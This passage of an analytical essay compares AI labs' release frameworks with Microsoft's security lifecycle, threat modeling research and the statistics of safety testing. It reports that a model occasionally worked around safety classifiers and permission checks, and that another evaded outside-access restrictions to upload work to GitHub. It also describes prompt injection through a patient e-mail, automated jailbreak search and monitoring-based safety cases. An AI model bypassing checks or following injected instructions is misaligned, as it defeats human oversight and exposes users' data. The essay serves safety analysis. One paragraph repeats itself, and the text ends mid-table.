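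Meta's question is useful to a company that wants to know what difference its own release would make. But if every lab asks it, each can cite the others' models to justify its own release, and the standard falls for all of them. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) warn of this kind of collective weakening in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*. A fixed baseline such as OpenAI's avoids this problem.

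### From a test result to a threshold

Few labs define a threshold as a score on a named test, such as 80%. Of the twelve companies METR compared, only xAI and Magic rely heavily on numerical benchmarks. Microsoft uses written descriptions to rate each model low, medium, high or critical in each area. For known weapons, a model is "high" if it gives meaningful help to someone with a scientific or technical education, and "critical" if it significantly lowers the barriers for someone with little skill.

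Anthropic specified its evaluations in advance until 2024. It said it stopped because its most accurate tests changed too often for the board to approve each one beforehand, and because a test chosen early might miss a new danger or raise false alarms. Its staff now gather the available evidence and use it to argue that a model is above or below the threshold. As a result, outsiders can no longer check the conclusion by looking up a score. In February, Anthropic (2026) conceded that ruling out that a model had reached its threshold for AI research had come to require judgements "more subjective than we would like".

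The current version of that threshold shows how hard it is to define one. A model crosses it if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times their cost. The threshold is also crossed if Anthropic observes or expects AI progress at double its earlier pace and finds it plausible that automation accounts for much of the increase. Progress itself must double in pace, so it would not be enough for researchers to become twice as productive. In Anthropic's example, an ordinary year brings three times as much computing power and algorithms three times as efficient, for a combined factor of nine. At double the pace, one year would bring two years of progress, for a factor of 9 × 9 = 81. In July 2026 Anthropic added that the threshold is not crossed if AI tools only offset a slowdown that has other causes.

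Four months later, Anthropic reached two different conclusions under this definition in two days. The system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, dated 9 November, said the model had probably not met the threshold. On 10 November, Anthropic told investors in an amended prospectus that the company had met it, "based on what we expect from future models". Zinner (2026) points out in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that both can be true, since the first judgement concerns a single model and the second concerns where the company's research is heading. The words "observe or expect" in the RSP allow this. But version 3.4 requires outside review of certain reports only when they cover a *model* that has crossed the threshold, and it is unclear whether a finding about the whole company counts.

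### When safeguards are good enough

At OpenAI, a model that reaches "High" may not be deployed until safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk. At "Critical", OpenAI requires safeguards while the model is still in development, whether or not it plans a release. Coulton (2025) reported in *OpenAI* that by December 2025 the company was planning as though new models could pose a high risk. This is a sensible way to handle doubtful test results, because staff can start on the protections without first proving the danger. The release decision then depends more on the judgement that the safeguards are sufficient.

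For known weapons, Anthropic promises to keep its protections at least as strong as its current ones, which include input and output filters, exemptions for vetted users, red teaming and security controls against theft of the weights. For these weapons, the RSP also recommends that every developer make a "strong argument" that individuals and small teams will not become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe by using the model or stealing it. Anthropic expects to meet this standard itself but does not guarantee it.

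Anthropic is even more cautious about the higher thresholds, where it won't commit to its own recommendations unless other labs follow them too. It argues that if one careful lab stopped while the others went on, the labs with the weakest protections would set the pace. The objection is that competition is when a lab most needs a binding rule, and this one stops binding then. Anthropic does promise to delay in two situations. The first is when it has, or is about to have, a model that crosses the threshold for AI research and there is clear evidence that no competitor is close. The second is when all competitors with such models can make strong arguments for their safety and Anthropic cannot yet match them. Both require detailed knowledge of competitors, which Anthropic admits it will often lack. Anthropic can also pause without a rule requiring it to, and at the end of November 2026 it paused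 the general release of new advanced models, according to *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026).

Labs usually defend their safeguards by pointing to the number of layers. This helps less than it seems to if the layers tend to fail together. Eslamimehr (2026), in *SAGE*, gives a bound for this:

P(every layer misses) ≤ γ + (1 − γ) × ε₁ × ε₂ × … × εₙ

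Here ε₁, ε₂ and so on are each layer's chance of missing an attack when there is no shared failure, and γ is the chance of a shared failure. If three filters each miss one attack in ten and fail independently, one attack in a thousand gets past all three. If there is also a 2% chance that an attack exploits a weakness they share, perhaps because the lab trained them on the same data, the bound rises to about 2.1%, and adding more filters with the same weakness cannot bring it below 2%. A lab that wants to show its safeguards are sufficient therefore has to measure how often they fail together.

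Anthropic set itself a measurable target for safeguards, which was to have an internal method for finding jailbreaks (ways of getting round a model's safeguards) that did at least as well as all the participants in its bug bounties combined. *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) reports that Anthropic met this target in October, after comparing an automated system with bounties on its biological weapons filters. This result shows that Anthropic is good at finding jailbreaks, though both methods may miss some.

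### Who decides and who can object

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, a group of leaders from different parts of the company, advises on whether to release a model. According to OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, the group reviews a report on the model's capabilities and another on its safeguards, then judges how much risk remains. OpenAI's leadership can approve or reject the group's advice, and a board committee oversees these decisions.

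At Anthropic, a senior employee called the Responsible Scaling Officer approves the relevant development and deployment decisions. The company also publishes a broader assessment, called a Risk Report, every three to six months. Internal experts draft it, other staff criticise it, and the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether it is adequate and what it means for deployment. They then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that elects some of the board's members. The board and the trust have to approve the report only if a major part of the case for going ahead is that rivals' models pose similar risks anyway.

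Employees have several ways to object, but none gives them a veto. At least 200 employees see the unredacted Risk Report. Anyone on the staff can report a suspected breach of the policy, anonymously if they wish, and can choose a recipient who does not answer to the Responsible Scaling Officer. The board gets a summary of such reports every quarter.

Outside reviewers cannot block a release either. Anthropic must use at least one when a Risk Report covers a model that has crossed the threshold for AI research and the public version leaves out information that matters to the assessment. The trust can also request a review at any time, and it approves the choice of reviewers. Reviewers must have no financial interest in Anthropic, and they can publish their disagreements. But they receive the report at about the same time as the board and have 30 days to comment, so they will normally finish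 after the chief executive has approved it. Anthropic hopes to move the review earlier. Amodei (2026), who runs Anthropic, writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company has also begun working with embedded evaluators, who are outsiders with access much like an employee's.

Anthropic and OpenAI both publish test results with each major release, Anthropic in a system card and OpenAI in its Preparedness findings. Anthropic also discloses where it has redacted a Risk Report and tries to give a brief reason.

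### Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1

Anthropic's release of 1 September 2026 illustrates these steps. In the system card, Anthropic concluded that the model had crossed the threshold for known chemical and biological weapons but not the one for novel weapons. Under the RSP, this meant filters for the public and exemptions for vetted users, which explains the split between Fable and Mythos.

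Fable also blocks some cybersecurity tasks, though the RSP has no cyberattack threshold that would have required this. Anthropic added those filters for other reasons, so a reader could not have predicted the form of the release from the RSP alone.

The system card also covers automated AI research, and METR, an outside organisation, tested the model. Anthropic did not have to produce a new Risk Report. For a release between reports, the RSP requires Anthropic to publish an analysis only if it finds the new model "significantly more capable" than every model whose risks it has already analysed publicly. That analysis can appear in a system card. The policy then left approval to the Responsible Scaling Officer.

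Misalignment was the hardest part to judge. Mythos 5.1 very occasionally worked around safety classifiers and permission checks, and the RSP sets no limit on how often a model may do this. The policy calls for an argument that AI systems will not carry out sabotage that makes a catastrophe much more likely, and this behavior could be consistent with that argument or undermine it. Anthropic decided it could release the model. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes the same two-part arrangement for the next model, released ten weeks later.

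### Safety cases

A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Stelling and colleagues distinguish three kinds of argument that labs use. A lab can argue that the model cannot do the dangerous thing (an inability argument), that safeguards would prevent the harm even if it could (a control argument), or that the model is unlikely to try (an alignment argument).

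The misalignment section of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, comes close to a safety case. Its argument consists of eight numbered claims. One, about inability, is that the models are unlikely to have strong abilities that they hide. Another, about alignment, is that severe misalignment that affects a model's behaviour everywhere, and that Anthropic has not noticed, is "very unlikely". Four further arguments support this alignment claim, based on earlier models, experiments in which Anthropic deliberately designed harmful training, the training of the models in question, and tests of their behaviour. A control claim is that if such misalignment did exist, Anthropic's defences would be "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe.

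The argument depends almost entirely on hidden, pervasive misalignment being very unlikely, because the defences against it are only somewhat likely to work. Two readers could accept every claim in the report and still reach very different estimates of the risk, depending on what they take those words to mean. If "very unlikely" means 2% and "somewhat likely" means 60%, the chance that the misalignment exists and the defences would fail is 2% × 40%, or 0.8%. If they mean 5% and 50%, the chance is 2.5%, about three times as high. These figures are invented, and the model would still have to attempt a catastrophe.

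Anthropic's own model, Claude, also reviewed the argument, and the report includes that review. The review may catch mistakes, but it should count for little as independent evidence. The RSP warns that once AI systems do much of the research behind a risk assessment, the assessors have to consider whether those systems manipulated the evidence.

### Beside Microsoft's Final Security Review

| | Final Security Review | Anthropic | OpenAI |
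|---|---|---|---|
| Independence of the reviewer | Central security team, outside the product team | Internal experts; outside review in some cases | Internal group of company leaders |
| Criteria fixed in advance | Exit criteria set for each project at the start; final judgement open | Thresholds fixed; tests and most future safeguards left open | Thresholds fixed; safeguards must "sufficiently minimize" risk |
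| Timing | Two to six months before completion | System card at release; Risk Report every three to six months | Before deployment; during development at "Critical" |
| Power to stop | No release until conditions are met and someone with authority approves | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Company leadership, overseen by a board committee |
| Feedback to earlier stages | Many bugs send the team back to fix the cause | Next Risk Report reviews past decisions and missed goals | "Critical" results require safeguards in development |

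The labs' thresholds are probably an improvement on Microsoft's review, which had no written description of the results that would require stronger protection. But Microsoft's process was better at sending a team back to remove the cause of a bad result. Anthropic's policy requires the company to review its decisions in the next Risk Report, which could be several months after the release. The policy doesn't require the company to change how it trains its models after a bad test result.

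### How precise the written rules are

Stelling and colleagues, most of them at the research group SaferAI, scored all twelve published frameworks in December 2025 against 65 weighted criteria. They adapted the criteria from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria cover identifying, analysing and treating risks, and governing the process. They published all 780 scores, one for each company on each criterion, with quotations and reasons. Anthropic scored highest at 34% and Cohere lowest at 8%, with a median of 18%. A company that copied its peers' best practice on every criterion would have scored 54%.

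The researchers scored companies' written commitments, and a lab can do more or less than it promises, so Anthropic's score of 34% does not mean that it does a third of what safety requires. They checked whether a commitment was present rather than how good it was, and many of the scores involved judgement. The criteria also follow an earlier proposal by Siméon Campos, one of the researchers on the scoring study, so a lab that disagreed with his idea of good risk management would lose points. The comparison between 34% and 54% is more informative because it uses only commitments that some company had already made.

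The most serious gap is in defining risk tolerance, the greatest risk a company will accept, stated as a probability and a severity. Every company scored below 25% on this. A lab could state, for example, that it accepts at most a one in 100,000 chance per year that its model helps to kill more than a thousand people. The figure would be hard to justify and harder to measure, but critics could argue about it, and anyone could see if the lab later raised it. A lab that uses words such as "acceptable" or "severe" instead can change how much risk it takes without changing the text. The researchers also found many phrases like "may consider" around decisions as important as a pause. Such vague promises are difficult to break, which matters legally because California can fine a company for breaking its own framework.

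Anthropic has since replaced the policy that was scored. Version 3.4 would probably score higher on governance because it gives the trust a say in outside reviews and sets rules for choosing reviewers. It might score lower on treating risk because it no longer lists in advance the controls that future models will need.

Vague rules may reflect immature science as much as reluctance to commit. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three kinds of problem: those on which researchers have not agreed, those where AI practice conflicts with established risk management, and those where everyone agrees on what to do but companies have not done it. The test scores missing from the rules are mostly a problem of the first kind. Anthropic has tried several definitions of its AI research threshold and seems to have had real difficulty with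 them.

The order in which labs make decisions conflicts with established practice. Under the standards that Ziosi and colleagues draw on, an organisation decides at the planning stage how much risk is acceptable, before it analyses any particular risk. Labs tend to test a model first and argue about whether the remaining risk is acceptable once the model is finished and customers are waiting. Ziosi and colleagues also separate the question of whether a risk is acceptable from the decision to deploy. Anthropic's Risk Reports combine the two, because they have to cover whether the benefits of its models justify their risks. Weighing benefits is reasonable, but without a limit set beforehand, a large enough benefit could justify almost any risk.

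Labs have the least excuse for weak governance, because banks and airlines have long had internal auditors and executives responsible for risk, and a lab needs no new science to create these roles. Yet seven of the twelve companies scored zero on internal audit, and at least half scored zero on having such an executive. Stelling and colleagues also found that the gap between the median company (20%) and the best practices combined (75%) was widest in governance.

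### A signed record for each release

Eslamimehr proposes to bind every release to a signed manifest. This file lists the capability tests, unresolved findings, thresholds for each kind of risk, access controls, plans for monitoring and withdrawal, who approved the release, and when that approval expires. A model is eligible for release only if the evidence for each kind of risk stays within the threshold in the manifest. The digital signature makes later changes detectable, so a lab could not secretly relax a threshold after seeing the results.

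For Mythos 5.1, a manifest would have listed the avoided permission checks as an unresolved finding, along with the rate Anthropic was willing to accept and the name of the person who accepted it. An expiry date would also suit models, because labs often change the filters around a model after release, and the original tests may no longer apply to what customers are using.

The proposal is untested as a way of making release decisions. Eslamimehr proved some properties of the design mathematically and sent 84 test cases to each of ten models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, but that experiment compared the models' answers and didn't try out the manifest at a lab. Signing the manifest also doesn't improve a poor test. If the signer can choose the limits on the day of release, the manifest will only record a decision the lab had already made.

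## Does threat modeling work, and does it carry over to AI models?

In threat modeling, a team works out what could go wrong with a design before anyone attacks it. People can learn a method in a few hours and use it to find real problems, but they also miss many. None of the main studies compares products built with threat modeling to products built without it. AI labs have adopted the practice and apply it to more kinds of risk. Software companies mostly ask what attackers could do to their products, but labs also have to ask what people could do with their models and what the models might do by themselves.

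### Threat modeling a small web service

To model threats to a hypothetical dentist's online booking system, an analyst begins with a data flow diagram, which shows where information comes from, where it goes and where it is stored. The patient's browser sends a booking request to a web application. The application saves the booking in a database and passes the patient's name and phone number to an outside company, which texts a reminder.

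Next, the analyst marks the trust boundaries, which are the places where data crosses between parts of the system that different people control or that have different privileges. One boundary lies between the browser and the application, because the dentist cannot control what a browser sends. Another separates the application from the texting company. A third surrounds the database if only the application should be able to read it.

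Microsoft's STRIDE method then supplies six categories of threat, whose initials make up its name. Applied to the booking request on its way from the browser to the application, they might produce this:

| Category | What could go wrong | Countermeasure |
|---|---|---|
| Spoofing | Someone guesses a patient's password and books as that patient | A second login step |
| Tampering | Someone on the same network changes the request on its way | An encrypted connection |
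| Repudiation | A patient denies having cancelled, and the dentist cannot show otherwise | A log of every request |
| Information disclosure | Someone on the same network reads the reason for the visit | An encrypted connection |
| Denial of service | A program sends thousands of requests, so nobody else can book | A limit on requests per user |
| Elevation of privilege | A patient alters the request so that it seems to come from a receptionist, and sees everyone's bookings | The application checks each user's role itself |

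Tampering, information disclosure and denial of service concern the data flow itself, while the other three threats concern the browser and the application at either end of it. Some analysts go through the diagram part by part, and others go interaction by interaction, as in this example. Both groups consult a catalogue of typical attacks, discard those that the design rules out and write down the rest.

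Scandariato, Wuyts and Joosen calculated in *A descriptive study of Microsoft's threat modeling technique* that diagrams with about 14 parts had an average of 214 possible threats. Analysts usually treat similar parts as one to shorten the list.

### Why Microsoft's security team ranked it first

Lipner and Howard report a consensus in Microsoft's central security team that threat modeling was the highest-priority part of the SDL, because product teams used it to direct everything else, including design, code review and testing. They also thought that bug counts understated its value, because a good threat model prevents some bugs from being written. These benefits depend on the team acting on the threat model.

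Lipner and Howard acknowledge that the ranking was an opinion. They based that part of their paper on anecdotes and the views of the security team, which also ran the SDL. Their point that threat modeling can keep bugs from being written is plausible, but it makes the ranking hard to check, because few recorded bug fixes could mean that threat modeling prevented the bugs or that it did very little. Microsoft's *Threat Modeling*, an article for developers, says there was no well-established way to measure a threat model. According to Scandariato and colleagues, Microsoft had never published any figures on how effective STRIDE was.

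### What students found and missed

Scandariato and colleagues tried to supply such figures in a study of 57 master's students in computer science. Over two years, 41 of the students worked in ten teams on a newspaper publishing system that had no security mechanisms yet. Each team spent 25 hours on average, split about equally between finding threats and writing them up. Two experts then marked the reports.

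The teams found 1.8 correct threats per hour of searching, or 0.9 per hour when the time spent writing is included. Of the threats they reported, 81% were correct (precision), but they found only 36% of the applicable threats (recall). In the third year, the other 16 students analysed a version of the system with login and access controls. They found 0.5 threats per hour, with a precision of 76% and a recall of 31%.

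One team found 53 of 55 threats while another found 8 of 60, and teams that spent more time did not do reliably better. The students thought the method was fairly easy and seemed unaware of how much they had missed. This is a problem for anyone relying on such a list, because a short list of mostly correct threats looks much the same whether or not it is nearly complete.

The recall figure depends on STRIDE's catalogue. The experts counted a threat as missed if it was in the catalogue, applied to the system and did not appear in the report. Trivial threats counted as much as disastrous ones, so the students may have done better on serious threats. But threats outside the catalogue could not count as missed.

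No group worked without STRIDE, but the third year allows a rough before-and-after comparison. Before using the method, all four teams neglected requirements for authentication (checking who a user is), although the instructors had explicitly asked for them. Afterwards, they required hard-to-guess passwords, protected connections and sessions that expire. Some of this improvement may have come from the teams spending longer on the system.

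The high precision may not hold elsewhere. In *A replication of a controlled experiment with two STRIDE variants* (Mbaka and Tuma, 2022), 45 students, nearly all in pairs, analysed a home monitoring system in a two-hour class. Precision was 40% for those who examined the system part by part and 43% for those who examined it interaction by interaction. The marking was strict, and entries without a proper description counted as wrong. One team submitted seven correct threats and 63 wrong ones.

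### Professionals with a deadline

In *Finding Security Threats That Matter*, Tuma, Sandberg and colleagues (2019) observed two teams of car industry experts. Each team had six hours to analyse an app that updates the software in a vehicle's control units. One team, of three people, used ordinary STRIDE, in which analysts list threats first and rank them afterwards. The other, of four, used an extended version, in which they first decide which assets matter most and then look only for threats to those.

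The STRIDE team documented 27 threats and the other team 13. But 15 of the 27 were too vague to judge whether they were real. One entry read: "We can lose the credentials. The phone can be hacked." That left the STRIDE team with 12 correct threats, compared with the other team's 13. Only four of the 12 were high priority, compared with eight of the 13, and the other team had also found all four.

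Only one team used each method, so the difference could easily come from the people. The second team also had an extra member, a trainee, and used its full time, while the STRIDE team finished about an hour early. The study does show that the length of a list is a poor measure. By the usual formula, both teams had a precision of 100%, because the 15 vague entries counted as neither right nor wrong.

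### New York City and the Netherlands

The study that came closest to measuring real results took place at New York City Cyber Command, which defends the city government's networks. In *The Battle for New York*, Stevens, Votipka and colleagues taught 25 of its staff a method from military planning called Center of Gravity. The analyst names an objective, finds the one asset it most depends on, lists what that asset needs to work, and asks what could take each of those things away. Staff had a one-hour class, then a one-hour individual session on their own work.

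After 30 days, 20 of the 25 participants said they were using its ideas in their daily routine, and 21 had carried out at least one of their own plans. After 120 days, Stevens and colleagues looked at the city's logs. Staff had installed 1,331 sensors on previously unmonitored computers, and the sensors had detected 541 intrusion attempts. A new second login step had kept attackers out of five privileged accounts. A one-day trial of a bug bounty proposed by a participant had found three flaws in a public web server.

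These figures compare what happened with what would have happened if the city had done nothing. No comparison group spent the same two hours on something else. The count of 541 also had no earlier figure to compare it with, since nobody could have counted without sensors. Sensors and second login steps are standard measures that work however an organisation comes to adopt them, so the question is whether the staff needed threat modeling to think of them. Perhaps they did, because the city already followed the usual compliance standards and still had these gaps, but a consultant with a checklist might have produced much the same list.

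In New York, managers tracked the plans on a board in the main meeting room, which seems to be unusual. Verreydt, Yskout and colleagues (2024), in *Threat modeling state of practice in Dutch organizations*, interviewed 13 security specialists at seven large organisations. Most used STRIDE loosely, to prompt discussion. They agreed that teams should start early and update their threat models regularly, but most teams modeled threats only once, often for software already in use and hard to redesign. Follow-up was usually left to the development team, and penetration testers later found problems that the team had never fixed. Most of the organisations avoided making threat modeling compulsory for fear that people would just tick boxes.

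The Dutch government's cyber security centre paid for the study and supplied the contacts, who were all already involved in threat modeling. Less committed organisations probably do less. If so, many companies fail Lipner and Howard's condition that someone must act on the results. Several of the specialists valued the discussion more than the document because it taught developers to think about attacks. That benefit may be real, but none of these studies measured it.

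### When instructions and data share a channel

*Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks* (Ee, O'Brien and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes attacks on an AI model from harm people do to the rest of the world by using one. STRIDE was designed for attacks on a system, so it should carry over most easily to attacks on a model.

Suppose the dentist adds an AI assistant that reads patients' e-mails and changes their bookings. Someone sends an ordinary request with a line in the middle telling the assistant to reply with tomorrow's patient list. This is a prompt injection, an input written to override the instructions a model has received. STRIDE classifies the result as information disclosure, but it doesn't provide a place to put the defence. In ordinary software, a programmer can make the application treat everything in a booking form as data and never as a command. A language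 model receives the dentist's instructions and the stranger's e-mail as one stream of text, and it may follow either. The analyst can still draw a trust boundary around the e-mail, but that boundary no longer holds once the text is inside the model.

In February 2026 Microsoft extended its SDL to deal with such problems. The extension covers six areas: threat modeling for AI, monitoring what a system does, protecting its memory, managing identities and permissions for AI agents, publishing models, and shutting systems down. Microsoft describes the approach and promises detailed guidance on each area, but gives no evidence yet that it works.

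Microsoft's later guidance on threat modeling, *Proactively identifying, assessing, and addressing risk in AI systems*, tells teams to map where untrusted data enters, decide what the system must never do, and plan how to detect and contain failures. It also counts accidents as threats, such as a user trusting a wrong answer. Most usefully, it tells teams to assume that the model will sometimes misread someone's intent and to limit the damage in advance. For example, the dentist's assistant could have access only to the bookings of the patient who wrote the e-mail, so it would have no list to send even if the e-mail asked for one.

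Microsoft's advice to rank risks by impact alone is less convincing. Microsoft argues that multiplying impact by likelihood makes rare disasters look unimportant, and gives the example of a behaviour that occurs once in a million interactions but thousands of times a day worldwide. The team's error in that example is to use the likelihood per interaction instead of the expected number of cases per day. A better reason to distrust this calculation is that nobody can estimate very small likelihoods well. But ranking by impact alone gives a team no way to choose between two possible disasters when one is far more likely.

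### Tests of threat modeling for AI

The few tests so far are small. *Emerging Challenges in Threat Modeling for GenAI-Augmented Systems* (Díaz Ferreyra, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) applied three methods designed for AI to one company's software, which reads customers' e-mails and writes market reports, and checked the results against a well-known list of the ten main security risks for language-model applications. The methods found different threats, so a company that used only one would have gaps. They gave limited help with risks from outside suppliers and from human behaviour. Because the study measured coverage of known risks, it does not show whether any of the methods would reveal a new one. Seven of the company's developers also rated the methods, after reading a report on the results rather than using the methods themselves.

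*STRIDE-AI* (Tsafac Nkombong and Schwarz, 2026) adapted STRIDE to AI and tried it on one chatbot. The resulting fixes cut the share of attacks that succeeded from 80% to 15%. The study had no comparison, so it can't show whether ordinary red teaming would have led to the same fixes.

Researchers have also tested whether AI could do the threat modeling. *Threat Modelling using Domain-Adapted Language Models* (Pourhanifeh, AbdulGhaffar and Matrawy, 2026) tested eight language models on sorting threats to 5G phone networks into the STRIDE categories, using 52 combinations of model and settings. Larger models generally did better, but not consistently or by enough to be reliable. Sorting threats that someone has already found is also the easier part of the job, and the students' main trouble was finding them.

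### From a threat to a safeguard

For harm that people do with a model, labs need a different kind of threat model, often called a risk model, which describes step by step how someone could use the model to cause harm. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Google DeepMind, 2025) proposes using threat modeling to identify capability thresholds, running evaluations to measure whether a model has reached them, and adding safeguards if it has.

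Suppose a lab worries that criminals with little skill will use its model to hold hospitals to ransom. A criminal has to get into the hospital's network, spread through it, lock the files and collect the money. Say the chances of success at these stages, without help from AI, are 50%, 2%, 50% and 40%. The chance that the whole attack succeeds is

0.5 × 0.02 × 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.002

or 0.2%, so 1,000 attempts a year would lead to two successful attacks. If a model made it certain that the criminal got in, there would be four. If it raised the chance of spreading through the network from 2% to 40%, there would be 40. The lab should therefore put most of its effort into testing that second stage, even though it would be much easier to test whether the model can write a deceptive e-mail.

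The same calculation gives a threshold. If the lab will accept at most ten successful attacks a year, the chance of spreading through the network must stay at or below 10%. The lab could build a copy of a hospital network and measure what share of unskilled volunteers complete this stage with the model's help. If 40% do, the model is over the threshold, and the safeguards have to bring the figure down to 10%. Cutting off the model's help for 79% of users would do that, since 0.79 × 2% + 0.21 × 40% is about 10%. Red teamers can then test whether the safeguards achieve this.

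All these figures are invented, and the calculation leaves out important factors, such as the extra people who would attempt the crime if it became easier. Still, the lab could use rough figures to decide which ability to test and how well its filters have to work. Stelling and colleagues want frameworks to make this connection. Their criteria require a measurable level of capability, a matching measurable level of protection, and a risk model that explains why that protection is enough.

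### Uses that nobody listed

The dentist's analyst could list every data flow, but a lab cannot list every use of a general-purpose model. Ee and colleagues point out that this makes it hard to identify all of the model's risks. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes complete risk models as extremely difficult to develop and recommends starting with a limited number of scenarios. It also notes that developers commonly use a model's capability as a proxy for risk.

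Capability is easier to measure, but it is only one part of the risk. If hospitals kept better backups and the chance of collecting a ransom fell from 40% to 4%, the risk in the example would fall by 90% without any change to the model. Risk can also rise while the model stays the same, and a lab that tests only its model may not notice.

The model itself is harder still to fit into STRIDE, which covers misuse of a system by people, whether outsiders or staff. Mythos 5.1 occasionally worked around permission checks without any attacker telling it to. An analyst can partly allow for this by drawing the model as a separate party with its own trust boundary, much like a new employee with access to some systems, and asking what it could do in each STRIDE category. This helps a lab decide which permissions the model should have, but not estimate how likely the model is to misuse them. For ransom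 attacks, a lab can at least consult crime statistics, but there is no comparable record of sabotage by AI models.

### Do risk models decide which tests labs run?

Risk models probably determine the broad areas that AI labs test. Labs test whether their AI models can help with biological weapons and cyberattacks because they can describe how such help would lead to mass harm. It is much less clear that risk models determine the particular tests within each area.

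Practical limits affect how labs test. For Mythos Preview, Anthropic ran its slower trials on a single snapshot. Because Anthropic no longer specifies its evaluations in advance, outsiders cannot tell whether it chose a test because of a risk model or because the test was available. Labs may also do more work internally than their published rules show. Anthropic put cybersecurity filters on Fable 5.1 although no threshold required them, so someone there had evidently considered that threat.

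A lab could settle the matter by publishing, for each test, the stage of a scenario it measures and the result that would change the lab's decision. Readers could then spot tests that serve no purpose and important stages that have no test. Some details of biological or cyber scenarios would have to stay secret, but outside reviewers could see the full version.

Such a list would cover only the threats the lab had thought of. Stelling and colleagues scored twelve companies, and most got close to zero for commitments to look for unknown risks. Experts could use a catalogue to measure what the students had missed, but a lab has nothing as complete for a new model.

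A lab could roughly estimate how many threats there are by having two teams work separately and comparing their lists. Ecologists use this method to count animals. If the teams work independently and every threat is equally easy to find, multiplying the two teams' counts and dividing by the number of threats both found gives the approximate total. In the car study, the teams found 12 and 13 correct threats, with six in common, which gives 12 × 13 / 6 = 26. Together they had found 19, so about seven were still missing. The real number was probably higher, because both teams tend to find the more obvious threats.

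## What can testing show about a model, and how early must it happen?

Testing can show that a model has a dangerous ability or sometimes misbehaves, but it is much worse at showing that a model is safe. An unsafe model may still pass if the testers ran too few trials, failed to bring out its full abilities, or used tests that it recognised. Testing just before public release may also be too late, because a lab's own staff may have used the model for weeks by then, and a thief can take it as soon as it exists.

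### What a last test is for

Lipner and Howard wrote in 2005 that penetration testing "is not the way to achieve security". The SDL was still new then, and Microsoft had not yet dropped any part of it. Microsoft's central security team thought threat modeling, code review, automated tools and fuzzing were all much more thorough. The team kept penetration testing in the Final Security Review, but mainly to judge whether a product was ready.

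A final test that finds many flaws is bad news because many more probably remain. Suppose penetration testers find one in five flaws. If they find two, about eight remain, but if they find 20, about 80 remain. Fixing those 20 leaves the product nearly as weak as before, which is why Microsoft's rule was to reopen the earlier stages.

A plan on Anthropic's Alignment Science Blog applies the same rule to models. If tests showed signs of misalignment, researchers would look quickly for the approximate cause, rewind the fine-tuning as far as necessary and try again. They would repeat this until the model appeared well aligned, or change plans if attempts kept failing in the same way. This is a research plan, and Anthropic's release policy doesn't require it.

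The plan works badly if most attempts produce badly aligned models. Suppose, for illustration, that the tests catch 90% of these and never reject a good model. If half of all attempts are bad, then out of 100 attempts 50 good models and five bad ones pass, so 9% of the models that pass are bad. If 90 of the 100 attempts are bad, ten good models and nine bad ones pass, so almost half are bad. A long run of failures should therefore reduce a lab's confidence in the model that finally passes. Trying again helps if the lab learns how to train better models. If it only learns how to satisfy its tests, the tests will catch fewer bad models.

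How far back in training the lab goes also matters. Google DeepMind's interpretability team found that most of Gemini's safety-relevant properties seem to come from pretraining combined with supervised fine-tuning, which is training on examples of good answers. Later stages, such as rewarding the model for good results, seemed to matter less. The finding surprised the team, which warned that it might not hold for other models or future versions of Gemini. Where it holds, a lab could learn a good deal by testing right after supervised fine-tuning, and repairing only the last stage would often leave the cause of a problem in place.

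### Tools that run throughout development

Lipner and Howard considered static analysis and fuzzing complementary. Static analysis examines the code, while fuzzing feeds malformed input to the running program. Fuzzing takes more work because a team has to build or adapt a fuzzer for each file format and network protocol, but this tailoring often lets it find errors that static analysis misses.

The nearest counterpart to static analysis is a set of automated evaluations that a lab runs on every checkpoint. Both are practical to repeat after each change, and both mostly find kinds of problems that someone has already described. But an evaluation only measures what a model does. Mechanistic interpretability aims to explain how the model does it, by trying to work out what the numbers inside the network represent. Anthropic's plan draws on such methods, but nobody can yet search a model's weights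 for bad behaviour as routinely as a scanner searches code for buffer overruns.

Automated red teaming is closer to fuzzing. Typically, one model writes attacks, another judges the target's answers, and the first model then varies the attacks that came closest to working. Anthropic's automated system for finding jailbreaks does this kind of work.

Fuzzing has an advantage over automated red teaming because a crash is easy to recognise. Automated red teaming needs a judge for each kind of harm, and the judge makes mistakes. Suppose ten of 100,000 attempts succeed, and the judge flags all ten along with 1% of the harmless answers. Staff then have to find the ten among about 1,010 reports.

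### How red teaming differs from penetration testing

Red teamers and penetration testers both play the attacker, but a penetration tester usually knows when an attack has worked, for example because they can read the payroll database. A red teamer who gets a model to describe part of a weapon still has to judge whether the description is correct, whether it would help anyone, and whether the same information is in a textbook. Two competent red teams can therefore report quite different results for the same model.

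Confirming that a fix works is also harder. A lab can train its model to refuse an attack, but the same request may still succeed when reworded or translated.

Microsoft used penetration testing mainly to judge readiness. Labs tend to use red teaming both to judge readiness and to collect attacks to train against. These two uses conflict, which is another reason to hide some attacks from the people who train the model.

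Red teaming also concentrates on failures a person can provoke, but some failures come from the model's own persistence. OpenAI describes a model that got around restrictions on outside access and uploaded its work to GitHub, a code-sharing site. The model found a way through after about an hour, while earlier models had given up. OpenAI concludes that checking single actions is no longer enough for models that may work on their own for days or weeks. Testers have to run such models for long periods too, which makes each trial expensive and limits the number of trials.

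### What a thousand clean trials prove

Suppose a lab runs 1,000 independent trials and the model misbehaves in none of them. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of such a clean result is

(1 − p)^1000

Suppose a lab runs 1,000 tests, drawn at random from the ways people use the model, and sees no failures. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of that result is (1 − p)^1000, which falls to 5% when p is about 0.3%. The lab can say with 95% confidence only that the failure rate is below about 0.3%. If people use the model ten million times a day, that still allows up to about 30,000 failures a day.

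As a shortcut, the limit is roughly three divided by the number of clean trials:

| Clean trials | Highest failure rate still plausible | Failures a day at ten million uses |
|---|---|---|
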